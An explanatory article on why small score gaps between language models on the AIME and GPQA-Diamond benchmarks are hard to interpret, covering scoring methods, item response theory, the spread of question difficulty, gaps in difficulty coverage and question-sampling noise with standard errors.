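# Small score gaps on AIME and GPQA-Diamond: question difficulty, noise and comparing model generations

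## What AIME and GPQA-Diamond measure and how they are scored

AIME and GPQA-Diamond are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. AI developers use them to measure and compare how well language models reason. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with 30 problems a year. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most of the models compared are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

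Evaluators usually report a single score, the percentage of the benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly, averaged over runs if there are several. A model that gets 24 of 30 AIME problems right scores 80%. The score gap is the difference between two models' scores in percentage points. A single score is easy to produce because a computer can mark the answers, and a developer releasing a new model can list it next to the scores of the previous generation and rival models.

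Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, started with GPQA-Diamond partly because it was easy to run, already widely used and still hard enough to separate models. AIME became more popular as leading models began to score too high on older mathematics benchmarks for those tests to tell them apart. OpenAI gave this reason for using AIME instead of MATH and GSM8K when it announced o1, an early reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

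The single score is ambiguous because it can describe either how well a model does on exactly these 198 questions or how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and warns that evaluators often fail to specify which they mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment on a sample of questions from a larger, unseen population. Generalized accuracy is normally what matters for comparing model generations, because few people need a model to answer the benchmark's own questions again.

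### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one stage in selecting the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, the two qualifying contests. Each AIME paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The MAA sets two papers a year, AIME I for the main date and AIME II for students who cannot attend then. It disqualifies anyone who sits both.

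The answer format suits machine marking. A blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right, so a model that knows nothing scores close to zero. Each correct answer earns one point, with no penalty for wrong ones. The problems run roughly from easy to hard. AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, an article on a community site for competition mathematics, puts the first few at the level of the AMC 12 and describes the later ones as extremely difficult by comparison. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reproduces a difficulty scale from 1 to 10 that rates problems 4 to 6 at level 3, 7 to 9 at level 4, 10 to 12 at level 5 and the last three at level 6, alongside introductory olympiad questions. Those ratings describe the difficulty for human contestants, and the same problems may not be hard for models.

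Developers generally combine the two AIME exams into one 30-problem benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of an open collection of benchmark code, uses 15 problems from AIME I and 15 from AIME II. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new competitions soon after they take place, also counts AIME as 30 problems. Neither gives a reason, but one may be that combining the exams halves the weight of each problem, from 6.7 percentage points to 3.3.

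A 30-problem score that pools both papers has no exact human counterpart, because no student may sit both. The closest human figure is the 84.4% that Balunovic and colleagues give for the top 1% of participants in 2025, or between 12 and 13 problems on a 15-problem paper. Each year brings new problems, so "AIME 2024" and "AIME 2026" are separate benchmarks. If one model is scored on the first and another on the second, the gap between their scores reflects differences between the exams as well as between the models.

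Marking needs some care even when every answer is an integer. Inspect Evals strips the typesetting from the model's final answer and compares the numbers. Balunovic and colleagues use a purpose-built program to extract answers and a language model as a second judge, then check by hand wherever the two disagree, because a few marking errors can distort the result on such a short test.

### GPQA-Diamond

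David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023. "Google-proof" means a web search alone should not turn up the answer. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* reproduces one about two quantum states with lifetimes of a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, which asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the two levels apart. The shorter a state's lifetime, the more uncertain its energy. Here the uncertainty is somewhat under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option, a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt, exceeds it.

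Two further experts in the same field tried each GPQA question, as did skilled non-experts, who had PhDs in other sciences and unrestricted access to the web. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists the three nested sets that resulted: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and the Diamond set of 198. A question entered Diamond if both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This rule is meant to select questions that are hard but sound, since agreement between experts is some evidence, though not proof, that the official answer is right. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

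That floor holds only for a model that follows the answer format. Epoch AI gives no credit unless the model states its choice in the required form, which is why Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% and open-mistral-7b scored 13% in its tests, both well below chance.

Leaderboards and papers often quote human results for GPQA-Diamond that belong to a different set of questions or a different group of people.

| Accuracy | Who answered | Which questions |
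|---|---|---|
| 65% (74% after an adjustment for clear mistakes) | GPQA's expert validators | Full set of 448 |
| 34% | GPQA's non-expert validators, with web access | Full set of 448 |
| 81.2% | GPQA's expert validators | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond |

Rein and colleagues give the 65% and 34% figures for the set of 448 questions in the abstract of the GPQA paper. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and *USA* both apply these figures to the 198 Diamond questions. The figures cannot be correct for Diamond, because its selection rule kept questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong, so the experts must have scored above 65% and the non-experts below 34%. The 81.2% comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. This figure is also puzzling,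 because if both experts had to be right on every Diamond question, their accuracy should be 100%. Presumably the rule let in some questions that an expert got wrong at first and then recognised the mistake.

The experts OpenAI recruited are a better comparison because nobody used their answers to choose the questions. A news report excerpted by Human Progress gives their score as just under 70%. Inspect Evals lists 69.7% and attributes it to the GPQA paper, but the number fits OpenAI's experts far better.

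Which model first beat human experts on GPQA-Diamond depends on the baseline used for the experts. OpenAI says it was o1, which scored 77.3% in September 2024, against a baseline of about 70%. Stanford HAI uses a baseline of 81.2% and says it was o3, a later OpenAI model that reached 87.7% at the end of that year.

### From single answers to a score

A reasoning model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one attempt and fail on the next. Its success rate on a question is the probability that it answers correctly on a single attempt. If it answers correctly in three of four attempts, the natural estimate of that rate is 75%.

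Pass@1 is the expected score when a model attempts each question once, which equals the average of its success rates across the questions. Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 AIME problems, solves four others half the time and never solves the last two. Its pass@1 is (24 + 4 × 0.5) / 30, or 86.7%, but a single run of the same model could score anywhere from 80% (24 correct) to 93.3% (28 correct).

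Evaluators therefore often repeat the test and report avg@k, which estimates pass@1 by averaging k independent attempts at each question. If the invented model gets 25, 27, 26 and 27 problems right in four runs, its avg@4 is 105 out of 120, or 87.5%. The number of attempts varies widely. Balunovic and colleagues use four, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper on longer reasoning, reports up to avg@128.

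Pass@k looks similar to avg@k but measures something different. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, defines it as the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. For the invented model, pass@4 is (24 + 4 × (1 − 0.5⁴)) / 30, or 92.5%, almost six points above its pass@1. Extra attempts raise pass@k, rather than just making it steadier as they do with avg@k.

Majority voting can shift a result just as much. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 in pass@1, and 83.3% when the most common of 64 answers to each problem was used. Voting can also change which model ranks higher. On GPQA-Diamond, o1 led its own preview version by 77.3% to 73.3% in pass@1, but the preview led by 78.3% to 78.0% with 64-answer voting. A gap between two scores is therefore hard to interpret unless both were calculated the same way.

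The standard error indicates how far to trust a score. It is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on AIME 2026, the model scored 76.7% (23 of 30 problems) with a standard error of 7.9 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

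A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error, using a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The usual calculation is the score plus or minus about two standard errors, which for GPT-5-nano gives roughly 61% to 92%. This relies on a large-sample approximation, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it understates the uncertainty on small benchmarks. In the paper's title, they set the limit at "a few hundred" data points, more than AIME has and arguably more than GPQA-Diamond has. Error bars on charts don't always show 95% intervals. Epoch AI draws one standard error on each side, so its bars are about half as wide as a 95% interval from the same data.

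### What one question is worth

One AIME problem is worth 100/30, or 3.3 percentage points, and one GPQA-Diamond question is worth 100/198, or 0.5 points. It helps to convert a gap into questions before interpreting it. On AIME 2025, for instance, Balunovic and colleagues measured 95.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 91.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, those scores correspond to 114 and 110 correct answers out of 120, a gap of four answers, which is equivalent to one problem.

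Scores have climbed steeply since 2023. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 2 (July 2023) at 35% and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at 87%, and by autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. AIME scores rose faster still, from GPT-4o's 9.3% on the 2024 problems to GPT-5's 95.0% on the 2025 problems. According to its *GPQA Diamond*, Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the leading models score too close to the attainable maximum for the test to separate them.

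Leading models score in the mid-90s, so the gap between one generation and the next can hardly be large. A small gap may be noise, since one lucky answer on a single run of AIME raises the score by 3.3 points. It may also hide a large improvement, because few questions still separate the models. If a model already solves 28 of the 30 AIME problems, its successor can gain at most 6.7 points, however much better it is.

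## How the spread of question difficulty shapes a score

The same improvement can raise the score a lot on one test and hardly at all on another. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an existing materials-science test, but *FrontierMat* (2026) reports an 18.7-point gap between them on its harder benchmark. Question difficulty alone could produce such a contrast, though part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since research problems call on skills that other questions may not.

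### Ability, difficulty and success rate

If pᵢ is a model's success rate on question i of a benchmark with n questions, its expected score is

S = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ) / n

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, links these probabilities to difficulty. It takes the pattern of right and wrong answers and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter logistic model, the success rate depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b:

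p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty solves it half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate |
|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A model that moves from 0 to 1 on this scale gains 23 percentage points on the question, while a model that moves from 4.6 to 5.6 gains only 0.6.

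To fit the formula, researchers run many models on the same questions and find the model abilities and question difficulties that make the results most probable. A simpler measure of difficulty is the share of models that fail a question. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reject this measure in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* because it ignores how capable the failing models are. When every model attempts every question, the one-parameter formula ranks questions in the same order as their failure rates, so its main benefit in that case is a scale on which distances are meaningful.

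On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the guessing rate instead of zero. If g is the chance of guessing correctly, the success rate becomes g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))). On GPQA-Diamond, where g is about 25%, a model whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty b succeeds 62.5% of the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 79.8%, a gain of 17 percentage points, compared with 23 on an AIME problem.

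Richer versions add more parameters for each question. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses four: difficulty, the guessing rate, the steepness of the curve, and a ceiling on even the strongest model's chance of answering correctly. A question with a steep curve separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. A low ceiling often indicates that the question has no clear answer.

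### Thirty questions and one unit of ability

Under the one-parameter formula, a small gain in ability raises the success rate p on each question in proportion to p(1 − p). The score therefore rises by the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions, multiplied by the gain. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at either 99% or 1%, so one question at 50% adds about as much to the rise in score as 25 questions at 99%.

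Suppose a 30-question test contains 24 questions that a model solves 99% of the time, four that it solves half the time and two that it solves 1% of the time. Suppose also that the model's successor is one unit more able.

| Questions | Success rate before | Success rate after | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 73.1% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 0.1 |
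| All 30 | 85.9% | 89.6% | 3.7 |

The gain is about one question, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the four questions in the middle. If the older model had had a 50% chance of solving each of the thirty questions, the same one-unit increase in ability would have raised the score by 23.1 points, from 50% to 73.1%. A reader who saw only the two score gaps would probably conclude that the first successor was a minor update and the second a big advance.

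This invented test has long-tailed difficulty, meaning the compared models solve most questions easily and a few are much harder than the rest. The four questions at 50% are the informative questions, which the models sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

A score does not show how many of the questions are informative, so a test with an average score near 50% is not necessarily sensitive to small gains in ability. For example, a model that always solves 15 of 30 questions and never solves the other 15 scores 50%, but a small gain in ability would not change its score.

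On real benchmarks, too, most of the distinctions between models come from a minority of questions. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 questions correctly and none answered another 5 correctly, so these 148 questions could not separate any two models. A band of 134 questions, a third of the test, accounted for 69% of its power to tell pairs of models apart.

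In the one-parameter model, p(1 − p) is also a question's Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an answer lets us estimate the test-taker's ability. Zhou and colleagues used the four-parameter version of this measure to choose questions from a pool of 41,871 across 11 benchmarks. They then ranked the stronger models among their 12 and compared the result with rankings based on human preferences. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), agreement was 0.24 with the whole pool, 0.24 with 1,000 random questions, and 0.90 with the 1,000 questions of highest Fisher information.

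Those figures rest on only a few strong models, so a few swapped pairs could change them a lot, and people's preferences are not the same as accuracy. In the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues also chose questions by the steepness of their curves alone, and all the strong models scored the same on the top 400. Those questions sharply separated weak models from strong ones but could not distinguish strong models from each other.

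Estimated abilities can show some gaps between models more clearly than raw scores do. *GIM* (2026), which presents a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, compares estimated abilities with raw scores across 47 model configurations. The two correlate at 0.986, so the ranking hardly changes, but the ability scale spreads out the models at the top of the leaderboard.

### Four tiers of AIME problems

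Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked for such a structure in AIME 2024. They ran six models eight times on each of the 30 problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was a general-purpose base model, and S1.1 and LIMO were versions of it trained further on roughly a thousand worked solutions. The other three, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and STILL-3, were trained on a much larger scale, and STILL-3 could also use tools such as Python.

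The results suggested four tiers:

- Four easy problems, which the base model solved more than half the time.
- Ten medium problems, which the models with a little extra training solved more than half the time.
- Twelve hard problems, which fitted none of the other descriptions.
- Four extremely hard problems, on which accuracy across the models stayed below 10%.

| Model | Easy (4) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | Score |
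|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| S1.1 | 100% | 91.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | 100% | 98.8% | 70.8% | 3.1% | 75.0% |
| STILL-3 | 100% | 97.5% | 72.9% | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98.8% | 78.1% | 9.4% | 78.8% |

The gains came from different difficulty tiers at different stages. From the base model to S1.1, the score rose by 41.7 points, 25.8 of them from medium problems. From S1.1 to DeepSeek-R1, it rose by another 22.5 points, 18.7 of them from hard problems. By then, the score on the easy and medium problems, which make up almost half of the test, was close to its maximum.

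Sun, Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of worked solutions used in training. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy on the hard problems from 28.4% to 52.1%, but raised the overall score only from 55.7% to 66.7%. The overall gain was less than half as large because most of the other problems were either already solved or still too hard.

DeepSeek-R1 and STILL-3 are half a point apart, which corresponds to 189 and 188 correct answers out of 240 attempts each. Despite the similar totals, DeepSeek-R1 got five more answers right on the hard problems, and STILL-3 got five more right on the extremely hard ones. STILL-3's lead on the extremely hard problems deserves some caution, because its 25% score there would result from solving a single problem on all eight attempts. Its use of tools might also explain the lead better than a general advantage on difficult mathematics.

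Sun, Zhou and colleagues point to the number of steps as a reason some problems are much harder than others. If each step succeeds independently, the success rate for the whole solution is the product of the rates for its steps. They split one geometry problem into four sub-questions, which LIMO solved 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. The product is 19%, and LIMO's measured rate on the whole problem was 12.5%. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step solution in 60% of attempts, and raising the rate per step to 99% increases that to 90%. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore produce a large gain on a long problem while barely affecting a short one.

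A model can sometimes solve a problem that it usually fails. LIMO scored 53.8%, some 25 points behind DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved almost 88% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90%. If a model solves a question with probability p, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Over a whole benchmark, the negative logarithm of pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts, can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero, meaning that the benchmark has a substantial number of questions that the model solves only very rarely.

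The tier boundaries fit models from early 2025. On AIME 2025, Sun, Zhou and colleagues had to drop the easy tier because the base model solved only one problem in more than half of its attempts. Models have since improved enough that the upper tiers are empty. Vals AI's *AIME* lists a top score of 98.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as of April 2026, which is too high for four of the thirty problems to remain unsolved.

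### Expert ratings and the 2025 Olympiad

Difficulty tiers based on model results are partly circular, because the same models' results are used both to define difficulty and to explain their scores. Ratings by human experts avoid this problem. Epoch AI rated problems from 2025 competitions on a ten-point scale by combining general ratings from the Art of Problem Solving with finer ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US Olympiad team. For AIME, a problem's position on the exam determines its rating.

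| Rating | Position on each paper | Problems in both papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4–6 | 6 |
| 4 | 7–10 | 8 |
| 5 | 11–13 | 6 |
| 6 | 14–15 | 4 |

Several models exceeded 95% at every difficulty rating from 2 to 5. On the four problems rated 6, the best result was GPT-5's 69%, or 11 correct answers in 16 attempts. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the whole test, which means it failed six of 120 attempts. If both figures come from the same runs, five of those six failures were on the four problems rated 6. A model that solved every easier problem and none of these four would have scored 86.7%.

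The count of four depends on the cutoff, and would be six on the scale in *Less is More Tokens*. Epoch AI warns that its sample is small, so it also looked at 15 problems of similar difficulty from HMMT, a student-run competition, on which GPT-5 scored 78%.

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's remaining failures at rating 6 to a lack of reliability rather than capability, since the model solved each of the four problems at least once in four attempts. Item response theory does not separate the two. A success rate of 69% places a model's ability 0.8 units above the question's difficulty, and if its ability rose further, it would solve the question more reliably.

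The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2025 was an extreme case of an uninformative spread of difficulty. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares this result with Chen's difficulty ratings, which run from 5 to 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 the five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50.

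The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, a range in which AI systems had already solved problems. In May, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. A year earlier AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. Any system with an ability between 25 and 50 would probably have scored five out of six on the 2025 paper, so the result could not show whether the new models could solve harder problems than earlier systems. Epoch AI does credit them with better reliability, because they had only one submission and wrote five complete proofs.

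This argument depends on human difficulty ratings, which were a poor guide to model performance on one problem in the same competition. No publicly available model solved Problem 1, the easiest for humans, when MathArena tested them. The problem is partly geometric, and Epoch AI suggests that the experimental models made up for poor spatial intuition with long algebra. It may have been harder for language models than its rating of 5 implies. If so, the experimental models' success on it is stronger evidence of their ability than Epoch AI's overall verdict suggests.

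### Gaps in the range of difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues turn the idea of an uninformative spread into a measurement. They place each question at a difficulty z between 0 and 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution of points along that line. If Δ(z) is the difference between two models' success rates at difficulty z, then their score gap is the average of Δ(z) over the questions:

D = (Δ(z₁) + Δ(z₂) + ... + Δ(zₙ)) / n

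The score gap between two models depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the models. Suppose two models score the same on easy questions and 30 points apart on hard ones. Their overall gap is 6 points on a test with 80% easy questions and 20% hard ones, and 15 points on a test with equal numbers of each.

Sun, Yu and colleagues' first measure, the difficulty distribution mismatch, is the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the spread the evaluator cares about. They prove that the error in a score gap is at most L times the mismatch, where L is the fastest rate at which Δ changes with difficulty. If Δ changes by no more than ten percentage points over each tenth of the scale, L is at most 1, and a mismatch of 0.08 can distort a gap by no more than 8 points.

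They use an even spread of difficulties from 0 to 1 unless there is a reason to prefer another target. They argue that an evaluator may not know at which difficulties two models differ, in which case an even spread is the only choice that preserves the models' average difference in the worst case. They do not claim that it is best for every purpose, and a developer whose customers mostly ask easy questions might reasonably want a test full of easy questions.

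The other measure is the largest gap, the longest stretch of the line with no question in it. Suppose training raises a model's success rate only on questions within a certain band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap, it can fit between two neighbouring questions. When it does, the success rate on every question in the benchmark stays the same, and repeated runs can't reveal the improvement because they only estimate those unchanged rates more precisely. A wider band must contain at least one question, so enough runs will detect the change.

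To measure difficulty, Sun, Yu and colleagues ran 12 models on each benchmark, with up to 32 attempts per AIME problem and four per GPQA-Diamond question. On their scale, 0 is the easiest question in the benchmark and 1 the hardest.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
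| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.263 |

Neither test looks badly lopsided. Ten of the study's 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and MATH-500, an older mathematics test, reached 0.164. The gaps in difficulty look more worrying, because just five of them cover half the difficulty range on each AIME test.

Much of that comes from having only 30 questions. If the easiest and hardest questions sit at 0 and 1 and the other 28 fall at random between them, the largest gap will average about 0.14 and the five largest about 0.46 combined. The AIME figures are close to both averages. The estimated largest gap also has a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, depending on the benchmark, so the apparent improvement from AIME 2024 to AIME 2026 may not be real. GPQA-Diamond's largest gap of 0.066 is small, but it is more than twice the roughly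 0.03 that random placement would produce.

Sun, Yu and colleagues agree that small tests have larger gaps in difficulty, but they regard the loss of coverage as real whatever its cause. The theorem supports this view, but it describes a worst case, in which the improvement starts and stops within a single gap. Under the one-parameter formula they use to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises success rates at every difficulty, including on the questions on either side of a gap, so an improvement can stay hidden only if it departs from that formula.

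Their own experiment suggests that training can produce such improvements. They first developed BenchFill, a procedure for writing questions of a chosen difficulty. A language model rewrites existing questions near a gap, another checks the answers, and the original 12 models attempt the new versions to provide an estimate of their difficulty. The most suitable versions are rewritten in the next round, and human experts review the final selection.

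Sun, Yu and colleagues then lightly trained three models, aiming to improve each one around a gap in one of the AIME tests. They compared scores before and after training, using 32 attempts per question.

| Model and test | Gain on the original 30 questions | Gain with one BenchFill question added |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, AIME 2024 | 0.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 1.0 points | 3.7 points |
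| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2026 | 0.2 points | 3.4 points |

None of the three gains was statistically detectable on the original tests, but all three were detectable with the extra question. When the added question came from a simpler rewriting method that did not search around the gap, none was detectable.

Working back from the averages, the success rate on the single added question rose by about 72 points for Olmo, 84 for Phi-4 and 100 for Llama. Llama went from never solving its added question to always solving it, while its score on the other 30 hardly moved. This looks more like learning to solve a particular type of problem than a rise in general ability. The experiment shows that AIME can miss a real and large change, but the researchers aimed their training at the gaps, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such changes.

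BenchFill versions of the three AIME tests are publicly available, with 50 questions for 2024, 52 for 2025 and 53 for 2026. They have smaller gaps and more questions than the originals, but scores on them can't be compared with scores on the originals.

### A tail that depends on the models

Sun, Yu and colleagues found a fairly even spread of difficulty because their models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Qwen3.5, with 397 billion. They wanted that range because difficulty estimates need test-takers of widely varying ability. In such a group, almost every AIME problem separates some models from others, so the result can seem to contradict the picture of a test with a few very hard questions at one end.

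A problem of medium difficulty may still fail to separate the two models that a reader wants to compare. Suppose that six strong models always solve a problem and six weak ones always fail it. Its average success rate is 50%, but it cannot distinguish any two of the strong models.

The thirty-question test from earlier behaves in the same way. Suppose a much weaker model solves each of the 24 easiest questions half the time and almost never solves the other six. It scores 40.1%, and one extra unit of ability raises that to 58.8%. This is a gain of 18.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the stronger model, because the test has 24 informative questions for the weaker model and only four for the stronger one.

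GPQA-Diamond has gone through this change. Zhou and colleagues ranked it first of 11 benchmarks for both Fisher information and room for further progress. The models in their study included DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, which have long since been overtaken. The questions are the same, but the top three scores on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard are now above 95%.

A single difficulty scale also fits GPQA-Diamond less well than it fits AIME. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that a model with a lower overall score beat a higher-scoring one on an individual question in about 4% to 6% of comparisons on the AIME tests and in 25% on GPQA-Diamond. Lucky guesses and fewer attempts per question on GPQA-Diamond probably explain some of the difference, and uneven knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry might also contribute. Zhou and colleagues ranked GPQA-Diamond last of 11 benchmarks for the steepness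 of its questions. A small gap on this test may therefore reflect different strengths as much as different overall ability.

Some benchmarks have a long upper tail of difficulty even across a broad set of models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) estimates difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 for the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. The median is 0.41, so the hardest question is about twice as far from the median as the easiest. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such long tails are typical. They cite earlier work for this claim, and their own data concern the market for expert evaluators. The AIME and GPQA-Diamond measurements do not support the claim across a wide range of models. Esposito and Zhang also argue that a question separates leading models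 best when its difficulty is close to the models' ability, which follows from p(1 − p).

Test designers can use that fact when they select problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes two sets that the MathArena team built from 2025 competitions. Apex contains problems that every tested model failed, and Apex Shortlist contains problems that at least one model failed. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), Apex has 12 problems and the Shortlist has 48, and the leading models of the time scored roughly 50% on the Shortlist. The Shortlist could already distinguish some of those models. Apex could not rank them at first because they all scored about zero, but it could be used to test their successors.

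Comparing two models on an existing test requires each model's results on every question, because a leaderboard score does not show how many questions could have separated them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish these question-level results. Its analysis of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, found that many no longer challenged models released after June 2024.

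## How the number of questions limits what a score can show

A model that scored 90% on this year's thirty AIME problems might have scored 83% or 97% on thirty others of the same kind, with no change in its ability. This uncertainty from the choice of questions is called question-sampling noise. Running the model again on the same questions does not remove it, and the main way to reduce it is to use more questions.

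### Questions as a sample

To measure this noise, Miller treats the benchmark's questions as random draws from the wider population. The score is then an estimate of the model's average success rate over that population.

The questions in AIME and GPQA-Diamond were not drawn at random. A committee composes each AIME paper to run from easy to hard, and GPQA's creators included a question in Diamond only if it passed their filter. Every model answers the same questions, and a repeat of the test would use them again. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the questions as fixed when the aim is to report performance on a published benchmark or to compare two models on it. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest scores exactly 50% on every run. Its score on that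 benchmark therefore has no uncertainty, but the random-sampling formula gives it the largest possible standard error.

A claim about a new model usually goes beyond the benchmark's own questions. A developer who announces a higher AIME score wants readers to conclude that the model is better at mathematics. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) connects this step from specific questions to a general ability with the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a mistake that Clark described in language research in 1973. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs, each using a different small selection of words, and find statistically significant differences in opposite directions. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but they cannot both be right about nouns and verbs in general. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) likewise warns that a statistical test that treats the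 questions as fixed supports conclusions only about those questions.

Ye accepts the population view when the problems stand in for a wider range of tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about which question the evaluator is asking. The choice affects how wide the interval should be. Ye cites a study of repeated runs on coding problems in which the usual interval, calculated by pooling all the answers, was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond itself but not on the wider population of questions.

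The population view suits comparisons of model generations. But the population contains only questions like those in the benchmark, so a standard error doesn't measure whether skill at AIME problems carries over to research mathematics. The population is also easier to picture for AIME, where a committee produces new exams every year, than for GPQA-Diamond, which has had only one edition.

### The standard error of a score

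Let p be the model's average success rate over the population, and suppose the model attempts each of n questions once. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent draws, averaging n of them divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

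SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, evaluators use the observed score in its place. When two models are tested on separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the two scores are about equal and the tests are the same size, that is about 1.4 times the standard error of either score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap.

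| Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% interval for the score | 95% interval for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | ±17.9 | ±25.3 |
| 30 | 90% | 5.5 points | ±10.7 | ±15.2 |
| 30 | 95% | 4.0 points | ±7.8 | ±11.0 |
| 198 | 50% | 3.6 points | ±7.0 | ±9.8 |
| 198 | 90% | 2.1 points | ±4.2 | ±5.9 |
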